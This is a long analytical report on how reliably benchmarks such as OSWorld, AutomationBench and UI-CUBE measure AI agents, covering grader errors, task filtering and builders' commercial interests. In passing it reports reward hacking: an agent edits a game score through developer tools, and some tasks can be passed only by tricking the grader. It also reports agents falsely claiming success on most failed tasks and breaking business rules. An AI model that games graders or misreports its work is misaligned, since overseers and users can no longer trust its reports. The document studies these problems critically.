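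WorkArena, the only business benchmark in the audit, had no wrong verdicts in its sample of 24 failures. Its graders compare database fields with values given in the instructions, so correct answers rarely take an unexpected form. The result may partly be luck, but if 15% of WorkArena's failure verdicts were wrong, a sample of that size would contain no errors only about 2% of the time.

The other rates are rough estimates. The 95% confidence interval is 10.4% to 22.0% for the overall figure and, by the same method, about 10% to 29% for OSWorld and about 10% to 42% for WebArena. The audit therefore doesn't show which of the two benchmarks has the worse graders.

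People and AI judges also disagreed about which verdicts were wrong. On the 104 runs that all four labelled, Claude found 7.7% of the verdicts wrong and one of the human groups found 20.2%. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 cases of rejected work instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10, so anyone who audits a benchmark from text logs alone will probably miss many of its errors.

XLANG Lab spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before first releasing OSWorld in 2024, but the benchmark still needed repair later. Some graders rejected spreadsheet formulas that gave the same result as the expected formula but were written differently. The builders had also marked some tasks as impossible that an agent then found a way to do. For example, an agent changed the background of a code editor by installing an extension.

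For *OSWorld 2.0*, two people complete every task, and the builders study runs by several agents to find valid solutions they had not thought of. An AI judge decides 11.5% of the total score, and at most half of the score for any task. Dong and colleagues' audit includes neither OSWorld 2.0 nor AutomationBench, so its error rates are only a guide to how often those benchmarks' graders might be wrong.

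Grader errors matter more under full completion, where a task counts only if every check passes. If a grader wrongly fails 1% of checks, independently of each other, perfect work would fail about 6% of tasks with 6 checks, 24% of those with 27 and 45% of those with 60. HarveyAI-Lab has about 60 checks per task, all decided by an AI judge, so even a very accurate judge could reject much faultless legal work. Under partial credit, the same errors would lower the score for perfect work by about one percentage point on average.

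### Graders that pass bad work

Dong and colleagues audited only failures, so their figures don't measure how often graders accept work they should reject. Simular describes one such case. In an OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to reach a target score in Chrome's dinosaur game, where the player jumps over obstacles. Opus 4.7 opened the browser's developer tools, set the score to 150 and sent it to the server. An older version of the grader passed this run, but the current one gives zero to any agent that opens the tools.

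*OSWorld 2.0* found that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of their runs. Many of those runs probably produced what the user wanted, but a grader that inspects only the final state may accept a result that the agent reached in a way the user would not have allowed. For example, the paper describes a task that asks for the shortest walking route. A grader that checks only the places along the route will accept a driving route.

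### How many points the errors are worth

If an agent's published score is s, a share w of its recorded failures is wrong, and a share v of its recorded passes is wrong, then its corrected score is:

corrected score = s + w(1 − s) − vs

If w is 15.3%, the audit's overall rate, and there are no false passes, correcting the errors adds 12.2 points to a score of 20%, 9.2 points to a score of 40% and 2.1 points to a score of 86%. These corrections are slightly too large because they count every broken task as a pass. Leaving the broken tasks out of the benchmark instead reduces the first two corrections to 9.6 and 7.7 points.

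On this calculation, grader errors matter least for the highest scores, because a high-scoring agent has few failures to correct. But the share of failures that are grading errors probably rises above 15% as agents improve, because a strong agent fails faulty tasks despite doing the work correctly, whereas a weak agent would have failed most of them anyway. It may therefore be more realistic to assume that a fixed share of tasks is faulty. The right-hand columns of the table assume, purely for illustration, that 5% of tasks have a fault that makes the grader reject even correct work.

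| Published score | Points lost if 15.3% of failures are wrong (95% interval) | Points lost if 5% of tasks are faulty | Share of failures that the faulty tasks explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.2 (8.3 to 17.6) | 1.1 | 1% |
| 40% | 9.2 (6.2 to 13.2) | 2.1 | 4% |
| 86% | 2.1 (1.5 to 3.1) | 4.5 | 32% |

If 5% of tasks are faulty and an agent is marked as failing all of them, a published score of 86% means it succeeds on 90.5% of the sound tasks. Its failure rate is then 9.5% rather than 14%, which matters to a company that has to plan for failures. The 4.5-point difference is also about as large as the 4.2-point gap between Claude Fable 5 and the best agent on OSWorld-Verified. All agents face the same faulty tasks, but one that tends to solve problems in unusual ways will lose more points under a rigid grader.

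False passes inflate scores, and they matter most at high scores, where there are more passes to get wrong. At a score of 86%, if only 2.5% of passes were false, they would cancel the entire 2.1-point correction for false failures. Without an audit of passes, it is unclear whether a score near the ceiling is too high or too low.

Repairs to other benchmarks give a rough check on these estimates. Terminal-Bench (2026) tests agents on work done through typed commands. After its maintainers fixed 28 of its 89 tasks, most of the agents they re-tested scored higher, by up to 12.1%. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which a grading fault lowered a score. A bug in HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%. On CORE-Bench, where agents reproduce published research, graders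 accepted too narrow a range of answers and understated Claude Opus 4.5's result by 17%. These cases are well known, so the errors in them are probably larger than usual.

Domain-specific benchmarks have faults too. Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in the airline tasks of τ-bench had understated leading agents' pass^5, the chance of succeeding in all five attempts, by nearly 50%. WorkArena's graders did well, but that doesn't show that other business benchmarks are reliable.

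New releases also mix repairs with other changes. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5 at maximum effort twice, with full completion rates of 31.4% and 44.3%. If Simular is right that the higher score comes from OSWorld 2.1, the new release may account for much of the 13-point difference, since the model is the same. Epoch AI reports that another 10% of OSWorld-Verified's instructions have changed since its release in July 2025.

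### Which gaps the scoring can close

When two scores come from the same runs, the scoring rule explains the whole gap between them. Opus 4.8's 54.8% and 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 come from the same runs, as do Sai's 73% and 28%. A buyer who sees two such scores should compare full-completion rates only with other full-completion rates.

The scoring rule explains less of the gap between different benchmarks. Opus 4.8 scores 63 points higher on OSWorld-Verified than on OSWorld 2.0 when OSWorld 2.0 counts only fully completed tasks. The gap shrinks to 29 points when OSWorld 2.0 gives partial credit, but OSWorld-Verified is still scored pass-or-fail in that comparison. Giving partial credit on both would leave a gap of at least 29 points, because partial credit can't lower the OSWorld-Verified score.

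The rule for counting success explains even less of the gap between OSWorld-Verified and AutomationBench, because both official scores already require the agent to get the whole task right. If 15.3% of the recorded failures on each benchmark were actually successes, Claude Fable 5's scores of 86.0% and 17.4% would rise to about 88% and 30%, and the gap would shrink from 69 points to 58. Grading errors on AutomationBench alone would close the gap only if about 83% of its recorded failures were actually successes.

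Better grading could widen this gap. AutomationBench's graders check records and messages in simulated applications, which is closer to WorkArena's method than to the text matching that caused grading errors in WebArena. If those graders make as few mistakes as WorkArena's did in the audit, correcting the errors in both benchmarks would raise the OSWorld-Verified score and leave the AutomationBench score unchanged.

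## How the tasks were chosen

Claude Fable 5's scores on OSWorld-Verified and AutomationBench remain 58 points apart even after generous corrections for grading errors. Much of that gap probably comes from the tasks. For OSWorld, XLANG Lab collected requests people make about everyday programs. Zapier started AutomationBench with work its customers had trouble automating, and then made the tasks harder.

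### Where the tasks come from

Some of OSWorld's tasks were written for the benchmark, and others came from forums, tutorials and similar places. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) lists the steps a person would take to do each task, worked out by hand. Most tasks came with a source that already gave the steps, such as a forum thread explaining how to change a browser setting. Taking tasks from public sources favours requests that fit into a short post and that a stranger can answer. A question about one company's customer records would rarely appear in such places.

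According to Clifton's *Introducing AutomationBench* (2026), Zapier first built the benchmark for its own use, to decide which models to deploy. It chose the six business functions because they are the most common among its customers, 3.7 million companies that run about 2 billion tasks a month. To find tasks within each function, Shepard and Salimans looked for workflows that are difficult to set up, starting with those that customers had submitted along with negative feedback on Zapier's AI agent service. They kept only the outline of each workflow, without any customer data. A workflow that an agent had handled without complaint was therefore unlikely to be included, so the tasks are not a random sample of customers' work.

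ShellBench's tasks are based on agent use more generally. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) describes everyday tasks derived from patterns in real, anonymised interactions with AI. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 100 tasks were modelled on more than 10 million interactions and that the best model completed 62.5% of the tasks. The builders also added outdated records and, in some tasks, malicious instructions for the agent to ignore, so the set is not a plain sample of everyday requests.

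### What OSWorld contains

Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld task by task when the best agents scored just under 70%. One reviewer categorised all 361 tasks, and a second checked a random sample. Most of the percentages below reflect how often the two agreed.

Abhyankar and colleagues counted the steps (clicks, key presses and text entries) that a person needs to complete the tasks. Most tasks take fewer than ten steps, and the median is six. In a typical six-step task, an image is already open and the agent must fill its background with green. About 12% of tasks need more than 20 steps and 5% need more than 50. One of the longest, at 104 steps, is to mark a set of multiple-choice exams and enter the results in a spreadsheet.

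Many OSWorld tasks require little use of the screen. About 15% can be done with only a terminal, for example force-quitting a frozen word processor. In a further 30%, the agent can replace much of the clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. For example, a short script can fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it. Epoch AI notes that agents with tools for running code score considerably higher than those that only use the screen. Since an agent can do nearly half of OSWorld largely in code, the difference between clicking and code is a poor explanation for the gap between OSWorld and AutomationBench.

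About 10% of the tasks have serious errors. Some graders are too strict. In one task, the user asks for hire cars "from the 10th to the 11th", but the grader also requires noon as the time on both days. Other graders are too lenient. In another task, the user asks to zoom out of a spreadsheet "a little bit", and the grader accepts any lower zoom level, even an unreadable 10%. If most of the faulty tasks have graders that reject good work, the top score of 90.2% is close to the highest an agent can get.

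Other tasks can be read in more than one way. One asks the agent to align a text box on a slide to the right, which could mean moving the box or the text inside it. One of Epoch AI's reviewers thought this task was hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended meaning. They found that the better someone knew the conventions for slides or spreadsheets, the fewer tasks seemed ambiguous. OSWorld therefore partly tests whether an agent can guess what an office worker would mean.

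The tasks have also changed over time. Epoch AI says the July 2025 repair changed most of the instructions, although XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the graders. About another 10% of tasks depend on live websites, so they can become easier, harder or impossible without anyone editing the benchmark. Changes in the tasks may therefore explain part of a rise in OSWorld scores over several years.

Task length explains much of the difference between OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, since Claude Opus 4.7 made about ten times as many tool calls on OSWorld 2.0. It explains less of the difference between OSWorld and AutomationBench. Shepard and Salimans report that Opus 4.7 averaged 29.8 tool calls per AutomationBench task, close to the roughly 30 for the original OSWorld. An API call can do more than a click, so the amount of work may differ, but AutomationBench's difficulty clearly doesn't come from tasks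 that take hundreds of actions.

### How Zapier made its tasks harder

Shepard and Salimans gave the workflow outlines to Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3, which helped generate the tasks. They revised the tasks many times for realism, difficulty and variety of applications, and made harder any that were too easy. They wanted the smallest models to solve only a few.

They developed techniques for making tasks harder by testing what was difficult for current models. The Meridian task uses several of these techniques, such as similar record names and a policy that the instruction does not refer to. They also put essential facts where the agent would see them only after making the right request, and wrote business policies in which one rule overrides another.

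In one task, the agent has to add a fire drill to a project plan, using the latest unread email about it from the facilities team. The inbox contains 30 irrelevant emails and six plausible ones. Of those six, one has already been read, one is about a safety audit and one is from the maintenance team. One of the two newest is marked as a draft and the other as superseded, and a policy in a spreadsheet forbids acting on either. That leaves one correct email, sent at 9:15 on 28 January. Six of the task's 11 checks are for mistakes, such as acting on the draft or posting the announcement in the wrong channel.

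Each of these traps could occur in a real office, but most inboxes probably have fewer than five wrong emails for every right one. Shepard and Salimans acknowledge that generated tasks may be unrealistic or even impossible, and that they could inspect only samples by hand.

The benchmark's builders wrote a hint sheet for each task to check that it could be solved. Each sheet lists the API requests to make and gives clues about their contents, but not the actual values. With these hints, even small models such as Haiku scored around 80% to 100%, and the builders expect large models to solve practically every task. This is good evidence that the necessary data exist and that the graders accept correct work.

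Without hints, Haiku 4.5 solved almost none of the tasks. This also fits the finding from the simple control tasks that most of the difficulty is in working out what to do. The hints cannot show how often real businesses have tasks like these.

### False reports of success

Agents that failed an AutomationBench task usually reported that they had completed it. This happened in 72% of Opus's failures, 84% of GPT-5.4's and 91% of Gemini's, according to Shepard and Salimans.

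At launch, Opus 4.7 succeeded on 9.9% of the tasks and falsely reported success on about 65%. Even if it reported all its real successes, only about 13% of its reports of success were true. The same calculation gives about 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9% for GPT-5.4. A manager who relied on the agents' reports would have learned almost nothing about which tasks were finished.

The traps probably make this problem worse. An agent that updates the wrong one of three similar records gets no error message, because the update works. In simpler work, a failure may more often produce an error that the agent can notice and report.

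Agents also break rules without being stopped. Artificial Analysis ran Zapier's private tasks and counted how often agents broke a business rule. The rate ranged from 0.46 violations per task for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 1.26 for Qwen3.7 Plus. Grok 4.3 took the fewest turns and did worse than more persistent models, which is consistent with agents stopping before the work is complete.

### What filtering does to a score

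Zapier rewrote easy tasks, while other benchmark builders discard them. Both methods favour tasks that particular models fail, and the effect is easier to calculate when the builder discards tasks.

Suppose a benchmark builder has 1,000 tasks and model A solves 600 of them. The builder discards those and publishes the 400 that A failed. If A fails them all again, it scores 0%.

Model B is equally good and also solves 600 of the original 1,000. If its failures are independent of A's, it solves 60% of the remaining 400 tasks, and scores 60%. If it fails exactly the same tasks as A, it scores 0%. Between these extremes, let p be both models' success rate on the original pool, and let φ be the correlation between their results, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The share of the pool that B solves and A fails is p(1 − p)(1 − φ). Dividing by the share that the builder keeps, 1 − p,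 gives:

B's score on the published tasks = p(1 − φ)

| Correlation between A's and B's results | Tasks B solves out of 400 | B's score | A's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 240 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 120 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 48 | 12% | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

A will not score exactly zero on a second attempt, because some of its failures were bad luck. The same formula gives this score if φ is the correlation between A's own attempts. With a correlation of 0.9, A scores 6%. An agent's attempts usually resemble each other more than they resemble another agent's, so A will normally still score lower than B.

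Filtering out the tasks that one model solves can put a worse model ahead of it. Suppose model A solves 60% of a pool of 1,000 tasks and model B solves 50%. If the published benchmark keeps only the 400 tasks that A failed, and B solves 100 of those, B scores 25% and A scores 0%.

Scores on a filtered benchmark can also rise very fast. Suppose a new model solves every task A did and 200 more. Its score on the full pool is 80%, 20 points higher than A's, but its score on the published tasks is 50%, up from A's 0%. If A had solved 900 of the original tasks, only 100 would remain. A new model that solved 50 of those would also score 50% on the published tasks, but its score on the full pool would rise by only five points.

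AutomationBench's launch results suggest that the choice of filter could greatly affect scores. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar scores but solved mostly different tasks, and the correlation between their results was only about 0.2. If Zapier had removed every task that Opus solved, Gemini would have scored about 7.5% on the rest and Opus close to zero. If it had removed the tasks Gemini solved instead, Opus would have scored about 8% and Gemini close to zero.

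The steep rise in AutomationBench's top score during 2026 fits this pattern. The progress may still have been large, since a large improvement in the models would also produce a steep rise. But a 41-point gain on hardened tasks does not imply an equal gain on business work in general.

### Filtering in practice

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested filtering by using 18 language models in turn to remove easy questions from four sets of language and common-sense questions. On one set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

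The ranking of the models depended on which model had done the filtering. When a model took a test filtered with its own base version, it usually fell several places and never rose. The filters also kept an unusually large share of questions on which human labellers disagreed. These were small models answering single questions, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size in today's agents.

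Filtering also changes what a benchmark covers. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) warns that filtering can remove skills a job requires just because the filtering model already has them. For example, routine record updates may be a large part of business automation, but a builder who discards every task that current models can do will discard most of these updates.

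Some recent domain-specific benchmarks were openly filtered for difficulty. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) began with 599 accounting tasks, grouped into simulated companies, on which leading models scored consistently high. The builders found this pool too easy, so they kept the ten companies whose 16 hardest tasks had the lowest average scores across Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the final 160 tasks, the best model met 56.4% of the grading criteria. Because the tasks were selected to be hard for models, this score doesn't show how much of an accountant's work agents can do properly. Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are also on the leaderboard, where they may be at a disadvantage against models that weren't used for filtering.

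Broken tasks are another problem. Every model fails them, so filtering out the tasks that a model solves never removes them. If 50 of the 1,000 tasks in the earlier example are broken, they make up 5% of the pool but 12.5% of the 400 tasks that A fails. If A had solved 900 tasks, half of the 100 it failed would be broken.

Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, looked for this problem in the records of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 3. Of its 639 scored tasks, 125 had never been honestly passed by any agent. Only 78 of these proved to be working tasks that agents had really failed. In 14 others the task builders' own solution did not pass, in eight the test environment kept failing, and in four an agent could pass only by tricking the grader. There was not enough evidence that the remaining 21 could be solved.

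A builder who selected tasks only for low pass rates would discard those that were too easy but keep the ambiguous ones. Among submissions that the maintainers rejected, the average pass rate was 64% for tasks that were too easy and 17% for ambiguous ones. Zapier's hint sheets are a reasonable protection against keeping ambiguous tasks, since they test whether an agent can complete the hardened task.

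### Surroundings built for the task

Benchmark builders choose both the task and the files and records around it. OSWorld often starts with the right document already open. Zapier creates a small simulated company for each task and adds misleading records to it. Neither setup is quite like starting work in a company that already has years of files.

In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) measured how much this matters. They reconstructed a pharmaceutical company from de-identified material that a real company donated. Two experts, each with over ten years in the industry, wrote eight tasks based on real events at that company. Each expert also put together a small set of files for every task, as benchmark builders commonly do.

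Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol then did the same tasks under two conditions. In half of the 192 runs they had the experts' files, typically nine per task. In the other half they had everything the employee could see, which was 775 files for some jobs. The instructions, grading and computing budget were the same in both conditions.

| | Experts' files | Everything the employee could see |
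|---|---|---|
| Grading criteria passed | 76.7% | 68.0% |
| Criteria for which the agent read the necessary evidence | 90.4% | 72.8% |
| Pass rate when it had read the evidence | 82.7% | 84.2% |
| Failures in which it never reached the evidence | 63 | 175 |
| Files and records read per run | 15.2 | 28.6 |

The agents did about equally well in both conditions once they had found the evidence. The larger collection lowered their scores because they found the evidence less often. AutomationBench agents also failed to find evidence when they gave up after one search or assumed that data must be in the customer database.

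The choice of files also affected how the agents compared. Grok 4.6 gained 12.8 points from the experts' files and Opus 5 gained 6.2, so Opus's lead shrank from 14.2 points to 7.7. Part of Opus's lead seems to come from being better at finding things, which matters less in a tidy folder. Switching from one expert's files to the other's also changed the pass rate on a task by 6.6 points on average.

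Using the files the experts had selected did not always help agents. On a task about defending a validation study, agents scored 13 points lower with these files, although they found the evidence equally often. Hua and Lian suggest that the experts had left out related records that helped to make sense of the evidence.

These estimates are rough because they come from only eight tasks at one company. The 95% interval for the 8.7-point difference in pass rates runs from 1.0 to 15.6 points. The effect is also small compared with the gap between OSWorld-Verified and AutomationBench. But the real company's files contained no traps planted to catch an AI agent. AutomationBench's simulated companies are probably much smaller than a real one and have a much higher proportion of misleading records, so a real office could be either easier or harder for an agent.

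### Which work a score represents

OSWorld's tasks are requests about common desktop programs, and most can be stated in a sentence or two. AutomationBench's tasks involve work across several applications that customers had found hard to automate and that Zapier then made harder. Neither set is a random sample of the work a company's staff do.

Zapier has a good defence for choosing hard tasks instead of a random sample if the aim is to track progress. As Lue Chee Lip and colleagues point out, a benchmark that current models nearly solve at release is of little use for measuring the next generation. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) likewise note in *We tried to automate Epoch* that builders often design benchmarks to measure progress over earlier AI, rather than to compare AI with people. Between April and October, AutomationBench recorded a large improvement, while OSWorld-Verified had little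 room left to show one.

Hard tasks are less useful for ranking agents that fail nearly all of them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compared ways of choosing a smaller set of tasks that would still rank agents correctly. Medium-difficulty tasks worked best, or tied for best, on five of eight benchmarks and came very close on the other three. By this standard, AutomationBench ranks the leading agents better now that the best of them complete about half its tasks, while OSWorld-Verified has become too easy to rank them well.

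The defence does not extend to estimating how often an agent will succeed at a company's own work. That depends on how much of the work is hard. If a share h of the tasks resembles AutomationBench and the rest are simple, the expected success rate is:

success rate = h × (score on hard tasks) + (1 − h) × (score on simple tasks)

Haiku 4.5 scored 1.5% on AutomationBench and 97% on Zapier's simple control tasks. If 10% of a company's tasks were as hard as AutomationBench's and the rest were like the control tasks, Haiku 4.5 would succeed on about 87% overall. That falls to 49% if half the tasks are hard, and to 11% if 90% are. These figures are probably too high, because real routine work is less tidy than the control tasks. Shepard and Salimans don't estimate the share of hard tasks among Zapier's customers, but a company could make a rough estimate of its own by sorting a few weeks of requests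 into hard and simple ones.

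## Who built the benchmark

Zapier, which sells business automation, chose the tasks in AutomationBench and set their difficulty. Several other domain-specific benchmarks were also built by companies that sell automation. UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, built UI-CUBE, ran its own agent on it and came first. Two months later, UiPath also advertised first place on OSWorld-Verified, a general benchmark.

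### UI-CUBE's tasks and scores

*UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues, 2025) describes 226 tasks that run in a web browser. The 136 simple tasks each test one kind of control, such as a date picker, a drop-down list or a table that the agent has to sort. Of the 90 complex tasks, 50 involve finding, copying or changing data, such as updating the salaries of everyone hired before a certain date. The other 40 use imitations of business software such as Salesforce (customer records), SAP (stock) and Workday (human resources). A script grades each task by inspecting the application's data or an answer the agent submits in JSON, a structured text format.

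UiPath tested five agents at three screen resolutions:

| Agent | Simple, 1024×768 | Simple, 1080p | Simple, 4K | Complex, 1024×768 | Complex, 1080p | Complex, 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 89.0% | 73.5% | 37.5% | 11.9% | 11.9% | 4.5% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 91.2% | 84.6% | 35.3% | 11.9% | 16.4% | 3.0% |
| UiPath with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.6% | 82.4% | 39.0% | 10.5% | 13.4% | 11.9% |
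| UiPath with GPT-5 mini | 90.4% | 89.0% | 51.5% | 13.4% | 26.9% | 14.9% |
| UiPath with GPT-5 | 94.1% | 91.2% | 69.1% | 17.9% | 28.4% | 11.9% |

The agents completed 67% to 85% of the simple tasks and 9% to 19% of the complex ones, averaged over the three resolutions. People who had never used the software completed 97.9% of the simple tasks and 61.2% of the complex ones. At 4K, the agents more often clicked slightly beside the right spot, and the Claude and OpenAI agents scored more than 50 points lower on simple tasks than they did at the lowest resolution.

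None of the complex scores is a possible percentage of 90 tasks, but all of them are possible with 67, so UiPath probably scored the agents on only 67 of the complex tasks. UiPath also gives slightly different complex scores on its website, such as 17.4% instead of 19.4% for its GPT-5 agent. The cause of these discrepancies is unclear, but they are too small to change the overall picture.

### Where UiPath's lead comes from

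UiPath's agent uses a language model to plan and a separate system to find the right spot on the screen. Other components check the results and trigger a new plan when something goes wrong. The Claude and OpenAI agents ran without this scaffold. The published results don't include GPT-5 without UiPath's scaffold or Claude with it, so they don't show how much of the UiPath agent's performance comes from the scaffold and how much from the model.

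UiPath's agent averaged 68.6% on simple tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash as its planner, slightly less than OpenAI's 70.3%. It averaged 84.8% with GPT-5 as its planner. Much of UiPath's lead therefore seems to come from GPT-5, which neither competitor used.

The choice of screen resolutions also affects the result. UiPath's GPT-5 agent beat OpenAI's on simple tasks by 3 points at 1024×768, 7 points at 1080p and 34 points at 4K. Without the 4K runs, its average lead would fall from 14 points to 5. Testing at 4K is reasonable because some staff have such screens, but a company that runs agents on virtual machines can usually set the resolution, so it would learn more from the 1080p results than from the average.

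UiPath also chose the competitors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 58.1% on OSWorld-Verified with a 50-step limit as of 31 October 2025, according to Yutori's copy of the official results. UiPath's GPT-5 agent had scored 53.6% with the same limit in September. The UI-CUBE paper, published in November, has no Sonnet 4.5 result. There may not have been time to test it, but UiPath's agent ranked first only among the agents UiPath tested.

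### Imitation software and first-time users

Each imitation application has between 2,000 and 4,000 lines of code and covers a few important workflows. This lets UiPath reset every task to the same state and lets outsiders run the tasks without buying SAP or Workday. But real installations have more menus, custom fields, access permissions and loading delays, which could make the same work harder. The work could also be easier in the real product if a model has learned its layout from manuals and screenshots. UiPath found that agents often failed to recognise unlabelled icons, a problem that may be worse in an imitation.

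The human scores are a poor guide to how trained staff would perform. The testers learned the applications as they went, and in many tasks they had to write JSON by hand. The grader rejects badly formed JSON before it looks at the content, so a misplaced bracket could fail work that was otherwise correct. Cristescu and colleagues nonetheless describe 61.2% as a realistic ceiling for current AI. They also report that people with minimal training reached 93.9% on WorkArena++, the harder version of ServiceNow's benchmark.

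The 61.2% also depends on how UiPath averaged the results. It gave seven groups of tasks equal weight, although one group has 40 tasks and the others have 8 or 10. Weighting the groups by size gives about 58%. People scored 100% on one of the seven, the project-board group, which the paper's table of human results lists under simple tasks. Without that group, the equal-weight average is about 55%.

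According to UiPath, each agent could take at most 50 steps. People averaged 73 to 75 steps on the copying and business-process tasks, which make up 50 of the 90 complex tasks. An agent can sometimes do more in one step than a person does, but the limit probably made some of these tasks impossible for agents to finish.

### Can better training fix the drop?

Cristescu and colleagues conclude that the fall in scores comes from fundamental limits in the agents' architecture, especially in memory and planning, and that better training or prompting cannot fix them. They argue mainly from a comparison with people, in which the agents achieved 68% to 87% of the human score on simple tasks but only 15% to 32% on complex ones. If the agents were just somewhat less capable than people, they argue, the ratio should stay about the same.

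That expectation ignores the length of the tasks. As with independent checks, an agent that gets each step right with probability q completes n steps with probability qⁿ. People needed an average of 5.6 steps for simple tasks and 41.4 for complex ones, about 7.4 times as many. The formula therefore predicts:

complex score = (simple score)^7.4

| Agent | Simple score | Predicted complex score | Actual complex score |
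|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 4.0 | 66.7% | 5% | 9.5% |
| OpenAI computer-use-preview | 70.3% | 7% | 10.5% |
| UiPath with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 6% | 11.9% |
| UiPath with GPT-5 mini | 77.0% | 14% | 18.4% |
| UiPath with GPT-5 | 84.8% | 30% | 19.4% |
| People new to the software | 97.9% | 85% | 61.2% |

Four of the five agents did better on complex tasks than the formula predicts. The calculation is crude, because agents can recover from some mistakes and some steps are harder than others. Still, one would expect ordinary unreliability to cause a steep drop over a longer task, and training can reduce that kind of drop. UiPath's GPT-5 agent has an implied reliability of about 97% per step. If that rose to 99%, it would complete 66% of 41-step tasks.

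UiPath's records show memory problems. In repetitive tasks, agents lost their place and then repeated or skipped items. Later results suggest that such problems are not permanent.

Cristescu and colleagues cited WorkArena++ as support because OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 42.7% on its basic tasks but only 3% on workflows that combine several of them. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports 40.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on 185 of these combined workflows. In the same study, further training alone raised a small model's score from 2.2% to 9.7%, a modest gain that contradicts the claim that training cannot help. No model solved any of the 57 tasks that involve reading dashboards, so progress has been uneven.

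Claude Opus 5 fully completed 31.4% of the workflows in OSWorld 2.0. No 2025 agent completed as high a share of UI-CUBE's complex tasks, which are far shorter and took people two and a half minutes on average.

Changing the agent's design can also help. *OSExpert* (2026) describes an agent that first explores a program to learn how to use it. The agent completed about 30% of long tasks, compared with about 10% for existing agents. This comparison has the same weakness as UiPath's, because the researchers built both the benchmark and the winning agent.

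A new UI-CUBE run would be the most direct test, but UiPath's results page lists no model newer than GPT-5. The 9% to 19% range is best read as a record of what agents could do in 2025.

### First place on OSWorld-Verified

On 14 January 2026, UiPath (2026) announced that its Screen Agent, now running on Claude Opus 4.5, had taken first place on OSWorld-Verified with a score of 67.1%. Four weeks earlier, Simular (2025) had announced 72.6% for its agent on the same benchmark. Simular's agent makes ten attempts at each task and selects one, while UiPath's makes a single attempt. UiPath's claim is correct only if the ranking excludes agents that make several attempts.

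UiPath's scaffold also contributed little to the score. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports an average of 66.3% over five runs without that scaffold, 0.8 points below UiPath's result from one run. When Simular ran its agent five times with single attempts, the standard deviation was 1.1 points, so a difference of 0.8 could easily be chance. Two other developers later reached 74.5% and 76.3% with the same model, using scaffolds that can also run code. UiPath deliberately used only the screen, which makes its score more relevant to a buyer whose software can be automated only that way.

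UiPath's descriptions of the two benchmarks are hard to reconcile. Its researchers wrote in the UI-CUBE paper that current agents "cannot yet function as reliable workflow automation tools" and that existing benchmarks reveal little about whether agents are ready for business use. In its January press release, the company described OSWorld-Verified as a way to validate agents for "enterprise-wide agentic AI deployments". In a *Technical Tuesday* blog post about the ranking, it told customers that a top place means "more confidence moving agentic UI automation into production".

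UiPath had switched to a newer model in the meantime, so its agent may have improved at business work. A UI-CUBE score for the new agent would have been evidence of that. An OSWorld-Verified score is much weaker evidence, because XLANG Lab did not design the benchmark to measure business work. The lab explains that, for lack of time and money, it chose common programs and avoided tasks that take very long or need deep professional knowledge.

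Further down, the blog post does distinguish the two tests, presenting OSWorld as a measure of broad ability and UI-CUBE as the test for business software. UiPath is more cautious still in its user guide, where it recommends ScreenPlay, the product built on Screen Agent, for small and critical parts of an automation. This advice fits both the UI-CUBE results and UiPath's business, which includes tools for combining many small steps into a workflow. A finding that agents handle single steps well but cannot yet run whole workflows is therefore convenient for UiPath. That is a reason to check the finding, but the low scores of UiPath's own agent make it more believable.

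### Zapier, AI laboratories and data companies

AutomationBench gives agents only APIs, while UI-CUBE lets them act only through the mouse and keyboard, on the grounds that agents in real deployments often have no API for the software they must use. The company behind each benchmark sells the method that the benchmark tests. Both methods suit some work, but neither benchmark compares them, so a buyer cannot use either score to choose between them.

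Zapier has less reason than UiPath to favour a particular model, since the models on its leaderboard come from other companies. It has more to gain from AutomationBench becoming the standard test. Clifton argues in the announcement that no other company combines real workflows and real tools on such a scale, which is a fair argument but also promotes Zapier. Zapier runs the private tasks for model developers on request, so outsiders cannot reproduce its official scores. Artificial Analysis has run those tasks separately, which provides a useful check.

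General benchmarks have commercial connections too. XLANG Lab thanks Google Research, Amazon's cloud division and Salesforce Research for funding. Salesforce researchers also helped write OSWorld and build CoACT-1, the agent that led the first verified results in July 2025. XLANG Lab runs submitted agents itself, so a sponsor would find it difficult to inflate a score, but a sponsor may still influence which software and skills seem worth testing.

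OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI, ByteDance and Simular, which compete on OSWorld, also helped to repair it by reporting faults. They had a strong incentive to report graders that rejected their agents' correct work and very little incentive to report graders that accepted bad work. The repairs therefore probably fixed more wrongful rejections than wrongful acceptances, which would tend to raise scores.

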